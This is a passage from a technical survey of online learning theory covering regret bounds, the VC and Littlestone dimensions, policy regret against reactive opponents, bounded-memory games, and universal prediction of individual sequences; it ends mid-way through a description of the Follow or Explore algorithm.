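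Freund, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge*, explain why the method needs no learning rate. In suitable units, exponential weights scores an expert by $e^{\eta R - \eta^2 t/2}$, where $R$ is the learner's regret against that expert and $t$ measures how much the losses have varied. Adding up this score over all learning rates gives

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{\eta R - \eta^2 t/2}\, d\eta = \sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{t}}\; e^{R^2/2t},$$

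which is, up to a constant, the score in their variant of NormalHedge. The algorithm behaves like a mixture over every possible rate, with no rate favoured in advance.

### Doing as well as almost every strategy

Lehrer (2002), in *A Wide Range No-Regret Theorem*, proves a result for a much larger set of rivals, which he calls alternatives. An alternative has two parts. The first replaces the learner's action with another, depending on the history and the action the learner was about to take. The second selects the rounds that count, such as only those on weekends. The learner does as well as the alternative if its long-run average payoff over those rounds is at least the average the replacement actions would have earned.

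For any probability distribution the learner chooses over alternatives, the theorem gives a single strategy. Whatever moves the environment makes, this strategy does as well as all the alternatives except a set of probability zero. If each member of a countable set has positive probability, none can be in the exceptional set, so the strategy does as well as all of them. The countable set can include everything that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can do. Hannan's theorem covers only automata with a single state, which always take the same action.

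For an uncountable set, "almost every" can exclude the alternatives that matter. Suppose the distribution picks a sequence of yes-or-no predictions by flipping a fair coin for each round. Whatever the true labels are, almost every sequence is wrong half the time in the long run, so a learner that also flips coins does as well as almost all of them. The sequence that matches the labels has probability zero. Lehrer's theorem therefore doesn't contradict the earlier result that no learner can compete with all sequences.

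Lehrer's proof treats each alternative as one coordinate of an infinitely long payoff vector and extends Blackwell's theorem to such vectors, but it gives no rate of convergence. For ordinary experts, the argument with prior weights gives a rate. If a set of experts with total prior probability $\epsilon$ all have losses of at most $L_\epsilon$, their combined final weight is at least $\epsilon\, e^{-\eta L_\epsilon}$, so for the best $\eta$ the learner's loss exceeds $L_\epsilon$ by at most $\sqrt{T \ln(1/\epsilon)/2}$. Over a million rounds, the learner makes at most about 1,860 more errors than any expert outside the best thousandth, measured by prior probability.

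### Thresholds and the VC dimension

Prior weights depend on how the learner describes its experts. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (Tiwari, Gray and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that choose a set of logical rules from a menu. In one example there are $2^{40}$ possible rule sets, but many imply the same facts, so only 4,104 different conclusions are possible. Equal weights on the conclusions give each a complexity of $\ln 4{,}104 \approx 8.3$. Equal weights on the rule sets can give a conclusion a complexity as high as $40 \ln 2 \approx 27.7$. The VC and Littlestone dimensions avoid this problem because they depend only on the predictions the class can make.

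Both dimensions apply to experts that are fixed yes-or-no functions. In each round the environment shows an instance $x_t$, such as today's air pressure. The learner predicts a label, 0 or 1, and then sees the true label $y_t$. Expert $h$ predicts $h(x_t)$. The standard example is the class of thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1, where the expert with threshold $a$ predicts 1 if $x \ge a$ and 0 otherwise.

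A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them, it contains a function that produces those labels. The VC dimension of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single point between 0 and 1, but they cannot shatter two points, because no threshold labels the left one 1 and the right one 0.

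If the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard result that a learner needs on the order of $(\text{VC} + \ln(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ examples to come within $\epsilon$ of the best error rate in the class with probability $1 - \delta$. In this setting, thresholds are about as easy to learn as any infinite class can be.

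An adversary can nevertheless make every learner fail on them by always asking about the midpoint of the interval where the threshold could still lie, then announcing the opposite of what the learner predicts.

| Round | Instance | Prediction | True label | Thresholds still consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | above 1/2, up to 1 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0 | 1 | above 1/2, up to 3/4 |
| 3 | 5/8 | 1 | 0 | above 5/8, up to 3/4 |

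The learner is wrong in every round, but the interval never becomes empty, so some threshold has made no errors. If the learner randomizes, the adversary can flip a coin for each label before the game and choose the midpoints accordingly. The learner then makes $T/2$ errors in expectation and some threshold still makes none, so the regret is as large as it is against the class of all sequences.

The difficulty is that the learner doesn't know which instances are coming. If it knew all $T$ instances in advance, it could run exponential weights over the labellings that thresholds can produce. There are at most $T + 1$ of these for $T$ points on a line, so its regret would be at most $\sqrt{T\ln(T+1)/2}$, or about 215 in ten thousand rounds.

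The adversary also needs unlimited precision, an assumption that *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) identifies as the key to the argument. After $T$ rounds the remaining interval has length $2^{-T}$, so each round requires one more binary digit. If only $c$ thresholds are possible, the adversary can force at most $\log_2 c$ errors, rounded down, before only one threshold is left. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, show that this bound is exact and that binary search achieves it. For thresholds stored as 64-bit numbers, the adversary can force at most 64 errors.

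### The Littlestone dimension and the Standard Optimal Algorithm

In 1988, Nick Littlestone generalized the adversary's strategy to any class. His construction uses a binary tree with an instance at each branching point. The left branch stands for label 0 and the right branch for label 1, so the next instance can depend on the labels so far. The class shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, it contains a function that gives all the labels on that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters complete trees of every depth.

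The Littlestone dimension is at least as large as the VC dimension, for which the adversary would have to use the same instance everywhere on a given level of the tree. It is at most $\log_2 N$ for a class of $N$ functions, because every path needs a different function. For thresholds on a continuous line it is infinite, because the adversary can keep bisecting forever. Some infinite classes still have a small Littlestone dimension. The class of functions that label exactly one real number 1 and all others 0 is uncountable, but its dimension is 1, because a learner can predict 0 until its first error, after which it knows the function.

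Suppose for now that some function in the class predicts every label correctly. An adversary that walks down a tree of depth $d$, always contradicting the prediction, forces $d$ errors from any deterministic learner. If it chooses the path at random, it forces an expected $d/2$ errors from a randomized learner. Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more than $d$ errors, where $d$ is the Littlestone dimension. The algorithm keeps the set $V$ of functions that agree with all labels so far, and each round goes as follows.

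1. It sees the instance and splits $V$ into the functions that predict 0 and those that predict 1.
2. It computes the Littlestone dimension of both parts and predicts the label of the part with the higher one.
3. It sees the true label and keeps only the part that was right.

Each error reduces the dimension of $V$ by at least one. If both parts had the same dimension as $V$, putting the current instance on top of the deepest tree each part shatters would produce a deeper tree than $V$ can shatter, so at least one part has a lower dimension. When the learner errs, the true label selects the part with the lower dimension or, if the two dimensions are equal, a part whose dimension is still lower than that of $V$. After $d$ errors the dimension is zero, so all remaining functions agree on every instance.

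Majority voting, which predicts the label that more functions in $V$ assign, makes at most $\log_2 N$ errors for the same reason, but it is undefined for infinite classes. Other natural methods can make slightly more errors than the best learner. For intervals, where the label is 1 between two unknown endpoints, an obvious learner predicts 0 until it sees its first 1 and then runs a binary search for each endpoint. Daga and Ramu show that, on seven points, an adversary can force this learner to make five errors, while the best learner never makes more than four.

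### From perfect experts to regret

Usually no function in the class gets every label right. The Standard Optimal Algorithm then fails, because one misleading label can permanently eliminate the best function. Exponential weights tolerates such labels but needs a finite number of experts. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) combines the two algorithms.

If the Standard Optimal Algorithm is run on the instances with the labels that any function $h$ in the class would give, it errs in at most $d$ rounds. Anyone who knew which rounds these were could reconstruct all of $h$'s predictions by reversing the algorithm's predictions in those rounds and following it in the others. The learner doesn't know the rounds, so it creates one expert for every possible guess. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026), in *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*,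 call such a guess a mistake schedule. An expert with a given schedule does the following in each round.

1. It asks its own copy of the Standard Optimal Algorithm for a prediction.
2. If the round is on its schedule, it reverses the prediction.
3. It feeds the result back to its copy as if it were the true label.

The expert needs the third step because it is imitating $h$, which may disagree with the true labels. For every $h$ in the class, one of the schedules makes its expert predict exactly as $h$ does. The learner runs exponential weights over all these experts, using the true labels to compute their losses.

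For the class in which exactly one number has label 1, each schedule contains at most one round. The expert with an empty schedule always predicts 0. The expert with schedule $\{t\}$ predicts 0 until round $t$, when it takes the current instance to be the number with label 1, and from then on predicts 1 only on that number. These $T + 1$ experts replace uncountably many functions, and the regret bound for ten thousand rounds is again 215.

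In general the number of schedules is

$$N = \sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{T}{j} \le \left(\frac{eT}{d}\right)^{d},$$

so $\ln N$ grows only like $d \ln T$. Ben-David and colleagues state the resulting regret bound as $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, d\, T \ln T}$. With $d = 10$ and ten thousand rounds there are about $3 \times 10^{33}$ schedules, and applying the finite-class bound directly to this number gives 620. For a small finite class the detour is a waste: 1,024 thresholds also have $d = 10$, but exponential weights on the thresholds themselves has a bound of 186. The construction shows that low regret is possible, not that it is practical, since the pool of experts is enormous and a single step of the Standard Optimal Algorithm can be intractable.

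Label errors do less damage if they are random. Ben-David and colleagues also consider labels that come from a function in the class but are each independently wrong with probability at most 1/4. For $d = 10$ and a million rounds, the general regret bound is about 8,300. With random errors, the learner disagrees with the true function in only about 1,030 rounds on average, even though up to 250,000 of the labels it learns from are wrong. The number of disagreements grows with $\ln T$ instead of $\sqrt{T \ln T}$.

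### The tight rate

To show that regret must grow with the dimension, Ben-David and colleagues divide the game into $d$ blocks of equal length. In each block, the environment repeats one instance from a shattered tree and flips a coin for every label. As in the earlier coin-flip game with two constant experts, the learner does worse than a strategy that always predicts the majority label. In a block of $k$ rounds, it makes at least $\sqrt{k/8}$ more errors on average. The environment then follows the branch for the majority label to the next block's instance, so some function in the class gives the majority label in every block. Over $d$ blocks of $k = T/d$ rounds, the expected regret is at least $d\sqrt{T/(8d)} = \sqrt{dT/8}$, which is about 112 for $d = 10$ and ten thousand rounds.

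That left a gap of $\sqrt{\ln T}$ between the two bounds. Alon and colleagues closed it in 2021 by proving that the optimal regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}$. A learner can therefore guarantee vanishing regret per round against a class of yes-or-no functions exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (2026) extends the $\sqrt{dT}$ rate to predictions with any number of possible labels, even infinitely many.

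If the dimension is infinite, prior weights may still bound the learner's regret against each expert separately. For example, the thresholds with finitely many binary digits form a countable class, but the bisecting adversary defeats every learner on it because the adversary's midpoints all belong to the class. If each threshold with $k$ digits gets the weight $2^{-2k}$, its complexity is about $1.4k$. With $\eta$ tuned for a 20-digit threshold, the regret bound against that threshold over a million rounds is about 3,700. The adversary can defeat the learner despite this bound only by never settling on a threshold. After $T$ rounds of bisection, the thresholds that fit all the labels have about $T$ digits or more, and for those the bound is larger than $T/2$.

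## Environments that react to the learner

A learner in a reactive environment can have no regret and still do badly, because ordinary regret evaluates every expert on the losses that the learner's own actions caused.

### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In each round of this game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. Suppose the learner's opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in round 1 and then repeating the learner's previous move. The table compares two constant strategies over 100 rounds. With payoffs instead of losses, regret is the best expert's payoff minus the learner's.

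| Learner | Opponent's moves | Learner's payoff | Best constant action against the same moves | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | cooperates 100 times | 300 | defect: 500 | 200 |
| Always defects | cooperates once, defects 99 times | 104 | defect: 104 | 0 |

The strategy with the much higher payoff has the higher regret. Nobody could have earned the 500 points, because the opponent would have stopped cooperating after the first defection.

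Defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating if the opponent cooperates, and 1 point more if the opponent defects. Each round in which the learner cooperates therefore adds at least 1 to its regret against "always defect". A Hannan consistent learner can cooperate only in a vanishing share of rounds, so its average payoff against tit-for-tat falls to 1. To average close to 3 points, it would have to cooperate in nearly every round, and its regret would then grow in proportion to $T$. As de Farias and Megiddo point out in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, such a learner cannot connect the opponent's cooperation with its own.

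Arora and colleagues describe a more extreme case. If taking a certain action always makes the loss of every action 1 in the next round, a learner can keep its regret close to zero by repeating that action forever, because the learner and every expert it is compared with lose 1 in almost every round.

### Policy regret

To write policy regret as a formula, let $\ell_t(x_1, \dots, x_t)$ be the loss in round $t$ if the learner's actions so far were $x_1, \dots, x_t$. Let $h_1, \dots, h_t$ be the actions that expert $h$ would have recommended if the learner had followed it from the start. Then

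$$\text{PolicyRegret}_T(H) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)\right] - \min_{h \in H} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(h_1, \dots, h_t).$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the better constant strategy is "always cooperate", which earns 300 points, so it has policy regret 0 and "always defect" has policy regret 196.

### One irrevocable mistake

Policy regret is a more meaningful target, but no learner can keep it low in every environment. In the standard example, "heaven and hell", the learner has two actions, left and right. One leads to heaven, where every later loss is 0 whatever the learner does, and the other leads to hell, where every later loss is 1. Heaven is on the left in one environment and on the right in another, and the learner cannot tell them apart before round 1.

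Whatever probabilities the learner chooses, one of the two environments sends it to hell with probability at least 1/2. Its expected policy regret in that environment is at least $(T-1)/2$, even though the class contains only two constant experts. Its ordinary regret over the rounds after round 1 is zero, because both actions have the same loss in each of those rounds.

Arora and colleagues use nearly the same environment to prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret if the environment's memory is unbounded. Their environment punishes the learner forever if its first action was the one it was most likely to take. With $K$ actions, the learner takes that action first with probability at least $1/K$, so its expected policy regret is at least $(T-1)/K$.

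More computing power doesn't help, and neither does seeing the losses of all actions, because the learner needs the information before its first observation. Restricting the class doesn't help either, since even two experts, few enough for low regret against coin flips, are too many here. A learner without prior knowledge therefore cannot be sure of doing nearly as well as the best expert in all reactive environments. Any positive result has to assume something about the environment, and ruling out traps is not enough. For example, an environment that predicts the learner's probabilities and sets each action's loss equal to its probability also causes linear policy regret for EXP3, the version of EXP4 that treats each action as an expert.

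### Environments with a short memory

One possible assumption is that the loss depends only on the learner's current action and the $m$ actions before it. Tit-for-tat has $m = 1$, and so does an environment that charges the learner for switching actions. Arora and colleagues show how to convert any algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low policy regret against such environments. The learner plays in batches of $\tau$ rounds, where $\tau > m$:

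1. The original algorithm picks an action.
2. The learner takes this action in every round of the batch.
3. It reports the average loss to the original algorithm, which treats the whole batch as one round.

After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the environment remembers only the repeated action. From then on the losses are the same as if the learner had taken that action since the start of the game. Only the first $m$ rounds of each batch can differ, by at most 1 each. If the original algorithm has regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, then

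$$\text{policy regret} \le \tau\, R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{mT}{\tau} + \tau.$$

Longer batches reduce the second term but give the original algorithm fewer rounds to learn from. For EXP3, whose regret grows with $\sqrt{J}$, the best batch length is of order $T^{1/3}$ and policy regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. In general, a regret bound of order $J^q$ becomes a policy regret bound of order $T^{1/(2-q)}$.

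In the Prisoner's Dilemma over a million rounds, this method uses batches of about 47 rounds. A batch of cooperation averages at least 2.9 points per round, even if the opponent starts it by punishing an earlier defection, while a batch of defection averages at most 1.1. Batching therefore lets the original algorithm detect that cooperation earns more. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound is about 42,700, so the learner's expected average is at least 2.78 points per round on the original scale.

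The learner doesn't need to know $m$, but knowing it allows a better choice of batch length. For $m = 10$, the same batch length gives a bound of about 235,000. Batches of about 345 rounds reduce it to 87,000.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) reports that the rate $T^{2/3}$ is the best possible with bandit feedback, by a lower bound that Dekel and colleagues proved in 2014 for learners who are penalized for switching actions. It also shows that low ordinary regret implies low policy regret if both players use stable learning algorithms, whose probabilities hardly depend on the last few moves. Exponential weights is one such algorithm. Two players who use it in the Prisoner's Dilemma end up defecting and earn about 1 point per round. Neither has much policy regret, because the other would have learned to defect anyway. Low policy regret therefore doesn't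 guarantee a good outcome if the opponent won't reward cooperation.

### Opponents that remind themselves

An opponent that looks back only one round can still be affected by the learner's much earlier actions. Suppose it cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. If the learner defects once, the opponent defects in the next round, and its own defection then keeps it defecting forever. Game theorists call this strategy "grim trigger". The loss depends on every action the learner has taken, so the mini-batch bound doesn't apply.

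Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that passing information forward in this way can make sublinear policy regret impossible, even if strategies depend only on the last round. To avoid this, they assume that the influence of past rounds on a player's action probabilities shrinks exponentially with time. Under this condition, recent play can make an action unlikely but cannot rule it out if the player would otherwise take it. For example, if a grim opponent forgives with probability 10% in each round, a learner that defects once and then cooperates again loses only about 25 points on average.

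*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) instead allows the environment unbounded memory but limits how strongly the learner's past actions can change the losses.

### Experts that do more than repeat one action

The results so far compare the learner with constant actions, which can be a low standard. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) gives an example with two actions, each of which has a loss of 1 if the learner also took it in the previous round and 0 otherwise. Repeating either action gives a total loss of $T - 1$ over $T$ rounds, so a learner that does this has no policy regret against constant actions, even though alternating between the two would give a total loss of 0.

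Mini-batches can handle experts that change their action at most $s$ times. The changes affect at most $s$ batches, so they add at most $s\tau$ to the bound. If the original algorithm can compete with such experts, the rate is still $T^{2/3}$ for fixed $s$, up to logarithmic factors. Against tit-for-tat, an expert needs only one change to beat constant cooperation. It earns 302 points by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last.

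Malik and colleagues compare the learner with all sequences of actions. No learner can reliably match the best sequence if the losses can change arbitrarily over time, because coin flips could determine them. The paper therefore assumes that a fixed rule gives the loss from the last $m$ actions. Learning can still take far too long. Suppose every action has a loss of 1, except that one particular action has a loss of 0 if the learner has just entered a secret code of 20 actions. With two actions to choose from, there are about a million possible codes, so the learner may need a very long time to find the right one even though it can try again after each failure.

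Learning is much faster if the loss of an action depends only on how often the learner took it in the last $m$ rounds. An agency that assigns tasks to workers might face such losses, because a worker who gets many tasks in a row may tire and make more mistakes. With ten workers and $m = 20$, there are only 200 losses to learn, although there are $10^{20}$ possible histories. Without noise, the agency could measure them all in 200 rounds by using each worker 20 times in a row, and then plan the best schedule. For noisy losses, Malik and colleagues prove a policy regret bound of order $mK\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms. No learner can do better than order $\sqrt{mKT}$. Their bounds don't cover the time it takes to compute the schedule.

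Experts can also be policies, which choose actions based on the current situation or the history. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) compares the learner with a fixed set of such policies. Each policy's score depends on how the opponent responds after the learner has followed that policy for $m$ episodes. If the opponent always gives the most damaging reply to the learner's current policy, the best expert is the policy with the best worst-case score. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) uses this example to show that learning an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games is a special case of minimizing policy regret.

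### Following each expert for longer and longer

Mini-batches have a fixed length, which the learner sets based on the length of the game. De Farias and Megiddo instead let the learner follow an expert for longer each time it selects that expert. They call each such period a phase. For every expert $e$, the learner records the number of phases $N_e$ in which it has followed $e$ and the average payoff $M_e$ it earned in those phases. Phase $i$ goes as follows.

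1. With probability $p_i$, the learner explores by picking an expert at random. Otherwise it picks an expert with the highest $M_e$.
2. It adds 1 to $N_e$ and follows the expert for $N_e$ rounds.
3. It updates $M_e$ with the payoffs it actually earned.

The last step is the main difference from exponential weights, which also credits experts with the payoffs they would have earned against the opponent's actual moves.

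Suppose the experts are "always cooperate" and "always defect" and the opponent plays tit-for-tat. The first phases can be misleading, because a learner that defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2 earns 5 points and then nothing. But ten phases with an expert add up to 55 rounds. After ten phases with each expert, cooperation has averaged at least 2.45 points per round and defection at most 1.73, whatever the order of the phases.

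The learner must explore often enough to get that far. With the original method's $p_i = 1/i$, it explores about 7.5 times on average in the first thousand phases. In *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, de Farias and Megiddo show that, at this rate, their bound on the number of phases needed grows exponentially with the desired accuracy $1/\epsilon$. If exploration declines more slowly, as with $p_i = 1/\sqrt{i}$, the learner explores about 62 times on average in the first thousand phases, and the bound grows only polynomially. A constant rate of exploration lets the learner keep up with an opponent that changes its strategy, but exploration then continues to cause some loss forever.

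### What the guarantee compares

If the method uses $p_i = 1/i$ or $1/\sqrt{i}$, then with probability 1 the learner's average payoff is, in the long run, at least as high as the average that each expert earned in the phases in which the learner followed it. (If an average keeps fluctuating, the guarantee applies to the lowest level to which it keeps returning.) This holds against every opponent, but it doesn't compare the learner's payoff with what an expert would have earned if followed from the start. In hell, every expert earns nothing, so a learner that earns nothing still meets the guarantee.

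De Farias and Megiddo use a game of Matching Pennies to show that no method can offer the stronger comparison in general. Each player picks heads or tails, and the learner wins a point if the choices differ and loses one if they match. The opponent has a secret string of, say, 20 choices. It plays at random for 20 rounds. If the learner's choices in those rounds match the string, the opponent plays tails forever, and otherwise it keeps playing at random. One expert plays the secret string and then heads forever, which wins every round after the twentieth. A learner that doesn't know the string has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching it, and if it fails, it gets no second attempt and averages zero points per round.

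The stronger comparison is possible if the opponent is flexible, meaning that the average payoff from following an expert converges to the same value, at some minimum rate, whatever happened before. Tit-for-tat is flexible towards both constant experts. From any history, cooperating for $s$ rounds earns at least $3s - 3$ points, so its average tends to 3, while the average for defecting tends to 1. In their second paper, de Farias and Megiddo need only a lower bound on what each expert can earn from any history, and the learner's long-run average is at least the highest of these bounds. For heaven and hell, the bound is again the payoff in hell.

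Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, ask when a learner can match the best possible policy instead of the best expert on a list. They assume that the true environment belongs to a known countable class and allows quick recovery from mistakes. After any $k$ rounds, however bad, an agent that now knows the environment must be able to catch up with one that acted optimally from the start, except for a loss that grows more slowly than $k$. For every such class, they construct a policy that reaches the optimal long-run average reward in each environment.

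Their learner acts as if it were in the first environment in the class that fits its observations. Occasionally it tests another in which it could earn a higher payoff, and discards that environment if the higher payoff doesn't appear. The tests do little harm because the learner can recover from them quickly. If recovery is possible but may be slow, Ryabko and Hutter guarantee only that the average payoff comes close to the optimum infinitely often, and it may fall in between. Neither result gives a rate. Poland and Hutter prove a rate, though a very slow one, for a learner that follows experts for increasing periods, even when the set of experts consists of all programs.

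### Bounded-memory games

In some applications, the payoffs depend on recent history as well as the opponent's choices. A hospital that fails to catch an employee snooping in patient records may suffer more if it has had other recent violations. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (Blocki, Datta and colleagues, 2018) models this with a game whose state consists of the last $m$ outcomes, which both players see. The experts include all fixed strategies, which assign an action to each state.

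They illustrate the effect of the opponent's reactions with a police chief who chooses between high and low inspection on roads used by tourists. The table gives the chief's payoffs.

| | Drivers speed | Drivers don't speed |
|---|---|---|
| High inspection | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Low inspection | 0.20 | 1.00 |

For any given behaviour by drivers, low inspection earns the chief slightly more than high inspection, so a learner with low ordinary regret ends up choosing it almost every day. Drivers who notice this will speed, and the chief earns 0.20 a day. Suppose each tourist stays for a week and stops speeding after seeing high inspection. The chief can then use high inspection on the first day of each visit and low inspection on the other six. This earns an average of 0.96 a day if the tourist obeys the limit on the first day and 0.88 if not.

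Blocki and colleagues call an opponent $k$-adaptive if it reacts to recent outcomes but regularly forgets everything, as a succession of tourists or temporary employees would, with $k$ setting the length of the periods between resets. Within each period, $k$-adaptive regret accounts for the opponent's reactions but holds the history before that period fixed. It equals ordinary regret when $k = 0$ and accounts for all reactions when $k = \infty$. Limiting how far back the opponent looks would not be enough, because the opponent could preserve information about older events through its own actions, as grim trigger does.

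| Type of regret | Players see only outcomes | Players also see each other's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ($k = 0$) | hard, but efficient to approximate | efficient to approximate |
| $k$-adaptive ($k \ge 1$) | hard | hard |
| Fully adaptive ($k = \infty$) | impossible | impossible |

"Impossible" means no algorithm makes average regret vanish, however long it computes. "Hard" means some algorithm does, but none is efficient unless NP = RP. Most computer scientists doubt that NP = RP, because randomized algorithms could then quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Blocki and colleagues prove that the efficient approximations for oblivious opponents leave an average regret of at most $\gamma$. Their running time is polynomial in the number of states for any fixed $\gamma$, but the exponent grows like $1/\gamma$.

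The proof of hardness turns a logical formula, made of many clauses such as "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$", into a game. Each state of the game stands for a variable. The opponent picks a random clause and leads the learner through all the states. In each state the learner chooses "true" or "false", and it earns a point if at least one of its choices satisfies the clause. A fixed strategy is an assignment of truth values, and the best one satisfies the most clauses. Choosing values at random satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, and doing reliably better is NP-hard even if some assignment satisfies nearly all of them. An efficient learner with vanishing regret would beat 7/8 and so solve an NP-hard problem. The opponent in this proof is oblivious, so the difficulty is entirely computational.

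For $k$-adaptive regret, Blocki and colleagues give an algorithm that treats long blocks of rounds as single rounds of an ordinary repeated game. The bound on its average regret shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$ but grows with the square root of the number of experts. With two possible outcomes and a memory of seven days, there are 128 states and $2^{128}$ fixed strategies. Blocki and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm could at least approximate the best of these strategies when the opponent adapts.

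## Comparing with every program that meets a resource limit

The comparison classes so far were lists of experts or families of functions. A class can also contain every strategy that meets a resource limit, such as every predictor with four internal states or every program that answers within a time limit. These classes matter for agents with limited computation because they contain the strategies that such an agent could have run instead of its own.

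### Finite-state predictors

A finite-state predictor has $S$ internal states, each with a fixed prediction of 0 or 1. After every label it moves to a new state that depends only on its current state and the label. The weather expert that predicts whatever happened the day before is a finite-state predictor with two states.

A transition rule specifies the next state for each combination of a state and a label, so a machine with $S$ states has $S^{2S}$ possible rules. It also has $2^S$ ways to assign predictions to states. If all machines start in the same state, $S = 4$ gives $4^8 \times 2^4 = 2^{20}$, or about a million machines. Exponential weights can treat each machine as an expert, with regret over ten thousand rounds of at most $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 20 \ln 2 / 2} \approx 263$. With ten states, the bound rises only to 515, but there are about $10^{23}$ machines, and no computer can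 update that many weights.

Feder, Merhav and Gutman (1992), in *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences*, found a way to compete with finite-state predictors of every size without listing them. They defined the finite-state predictability of an infinite sequence as the lowest long-run error rate that such predictors can approach on it as their number of states grows. This rate is 0 for a periodic sequence and never more than 1/2.

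Some very simple sequences are too hard for finite-state machines. A short program can generate the sequence 0 1 00 01 10 11 000 …, which lists all binary words in order. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) gives it as the standard example of a sequence that looks maximally complex to these machines. They cannot compress it, and Feder and colleagues prove that this means they cannot predict it better than chance. If they can compress a sequence to half its length at best, its finite-state predictability, the lowest fraction of errors they can achieve, lies between 11% and 25%.

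### Markov and Lempel-Ziv predictors

A Markov predictor of order $k$ is a finite-state predictor whose state is simply the last $k$ labels. Feder and colleagues prove that on any sequence, the error rate of the best Markov predictor of order $k$ exceeds that of the best $S$-state machine by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln S}{2(k+1)}}.$$

A predictor that knew the last $j$ labels and the state the $S$-state machine was in $j$ rounds ago could work out the machine's current state, so it would do at least as well as the machine. Its only advantage over a Markov predictor would be knowing the old state, which carries at most $\log_2 S$ bits. The information that the old state adds about the next label, summed over $j = 0, 1, \dots, k$, is also at most $\log_2 S$ bits. For some $j$ it is therefore at most $\log_2(S)/(k+1)$ bits, which is too little to improve the error rate by much.

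The bound is loose. For four-state machines, it allows a gap of 25 percentage points at $k = 10$ and guarantees a gap below 10 points only when $k$ is at least 69. But the gap shrinks to zero as $k$ grows, which is enough for a result about the long run.

A learner can compete with all Markov predictors of order $k$ without keeping a weight for each. For every possible string of $k$ labels (a context), it counts how often 0 and 1 came next. It predicts the more frequent label but randomizes when the two counts are nearly equal. If it randomized only at exact ties, as Randomized Greedy does, with $k = 0$ it would be wrong 75% of the time on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ….

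With $k = 10$, the learner needs 1,024 pairs of counts to compete with $2^{1024}$ predictors. Each context is a separate game, and regret after $n$ rounds of that game is at most $\sqrt{n+1} + 1/2$. Total regret over a million rounds is at most about 32,500, or 3.3% of the rounds.

To compete with finite-state predictors of every size, the learner increases $k$ over time, but slowly enough that most contexts still come up often. Feder and colleagues let $k$ grow in proportion to $\log t$. For every sequence, the learner's long-run error rate is then no higher than the sequence's finite-state predictability.

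The Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm provides contexts that lengthen automatically. It cuts the sequence into phrases, each the shortest string that is not yet a phrase. For example, it splits 00101010100 into 0, 01, 010, 1 and 0100. The learner's context is the part of the current phrase it has already seen, so contexts get longer as the phrases do. According to *On Jacob Ziv's Individual-Sequence Approach to Information Theory* (2024), a similar mechanism had appeared a year earlier in work on gambling, where a finite-state machine decides what share of its capital to bet on the next outcome.

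This predictor also attains the finite-state predictability of every sequence, but the bound on its excess error rate shrinks slowly, like $1/\sqrt{\log T}$. After a million rounds, the learner must continue to round $10^{24}$ to halve the bound. Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction I*, calls the regret "barely sublinear" and offers an efficient alternative for highly repetitive sequences. The alternative predictor makes on the order of $m \log T$ errors, where $m$ is the length of the shortest list of instructions that builds the sequence by joining earlier pieces. Because this bounds errors rather than regret, it guarantees little for a sequence that no short list can build, even if some simple expert predicts most of its labels.

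The class also must not grow too quickly as the game gets longer. *On context-tree prediction of individual sequences* considers predictors whose contexts vary in length, and proves that no learner can match the best such predictor on every sequence if the number of contexts grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Each context then comes up only a few times on average, which is too few to learn from.

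### Follow or Explore

Poland and Hutter use all programs as experts. Their algorithm, Follow or Explore, handles reactive environments and bandit feedback. Expert $i$ is the $i$-th program of a universal computer, with prior weight $w_i = 2^{-\text{length}}$ and complexity $k_i = \ln(1/w_i)$. The learner plays in phases and lets one expert choose its actions in each phase. Phase $t$ goes as follows.

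1. The learner adds to its active pool any expert whose entry time, $(1/w_i)^{16}$, has come.
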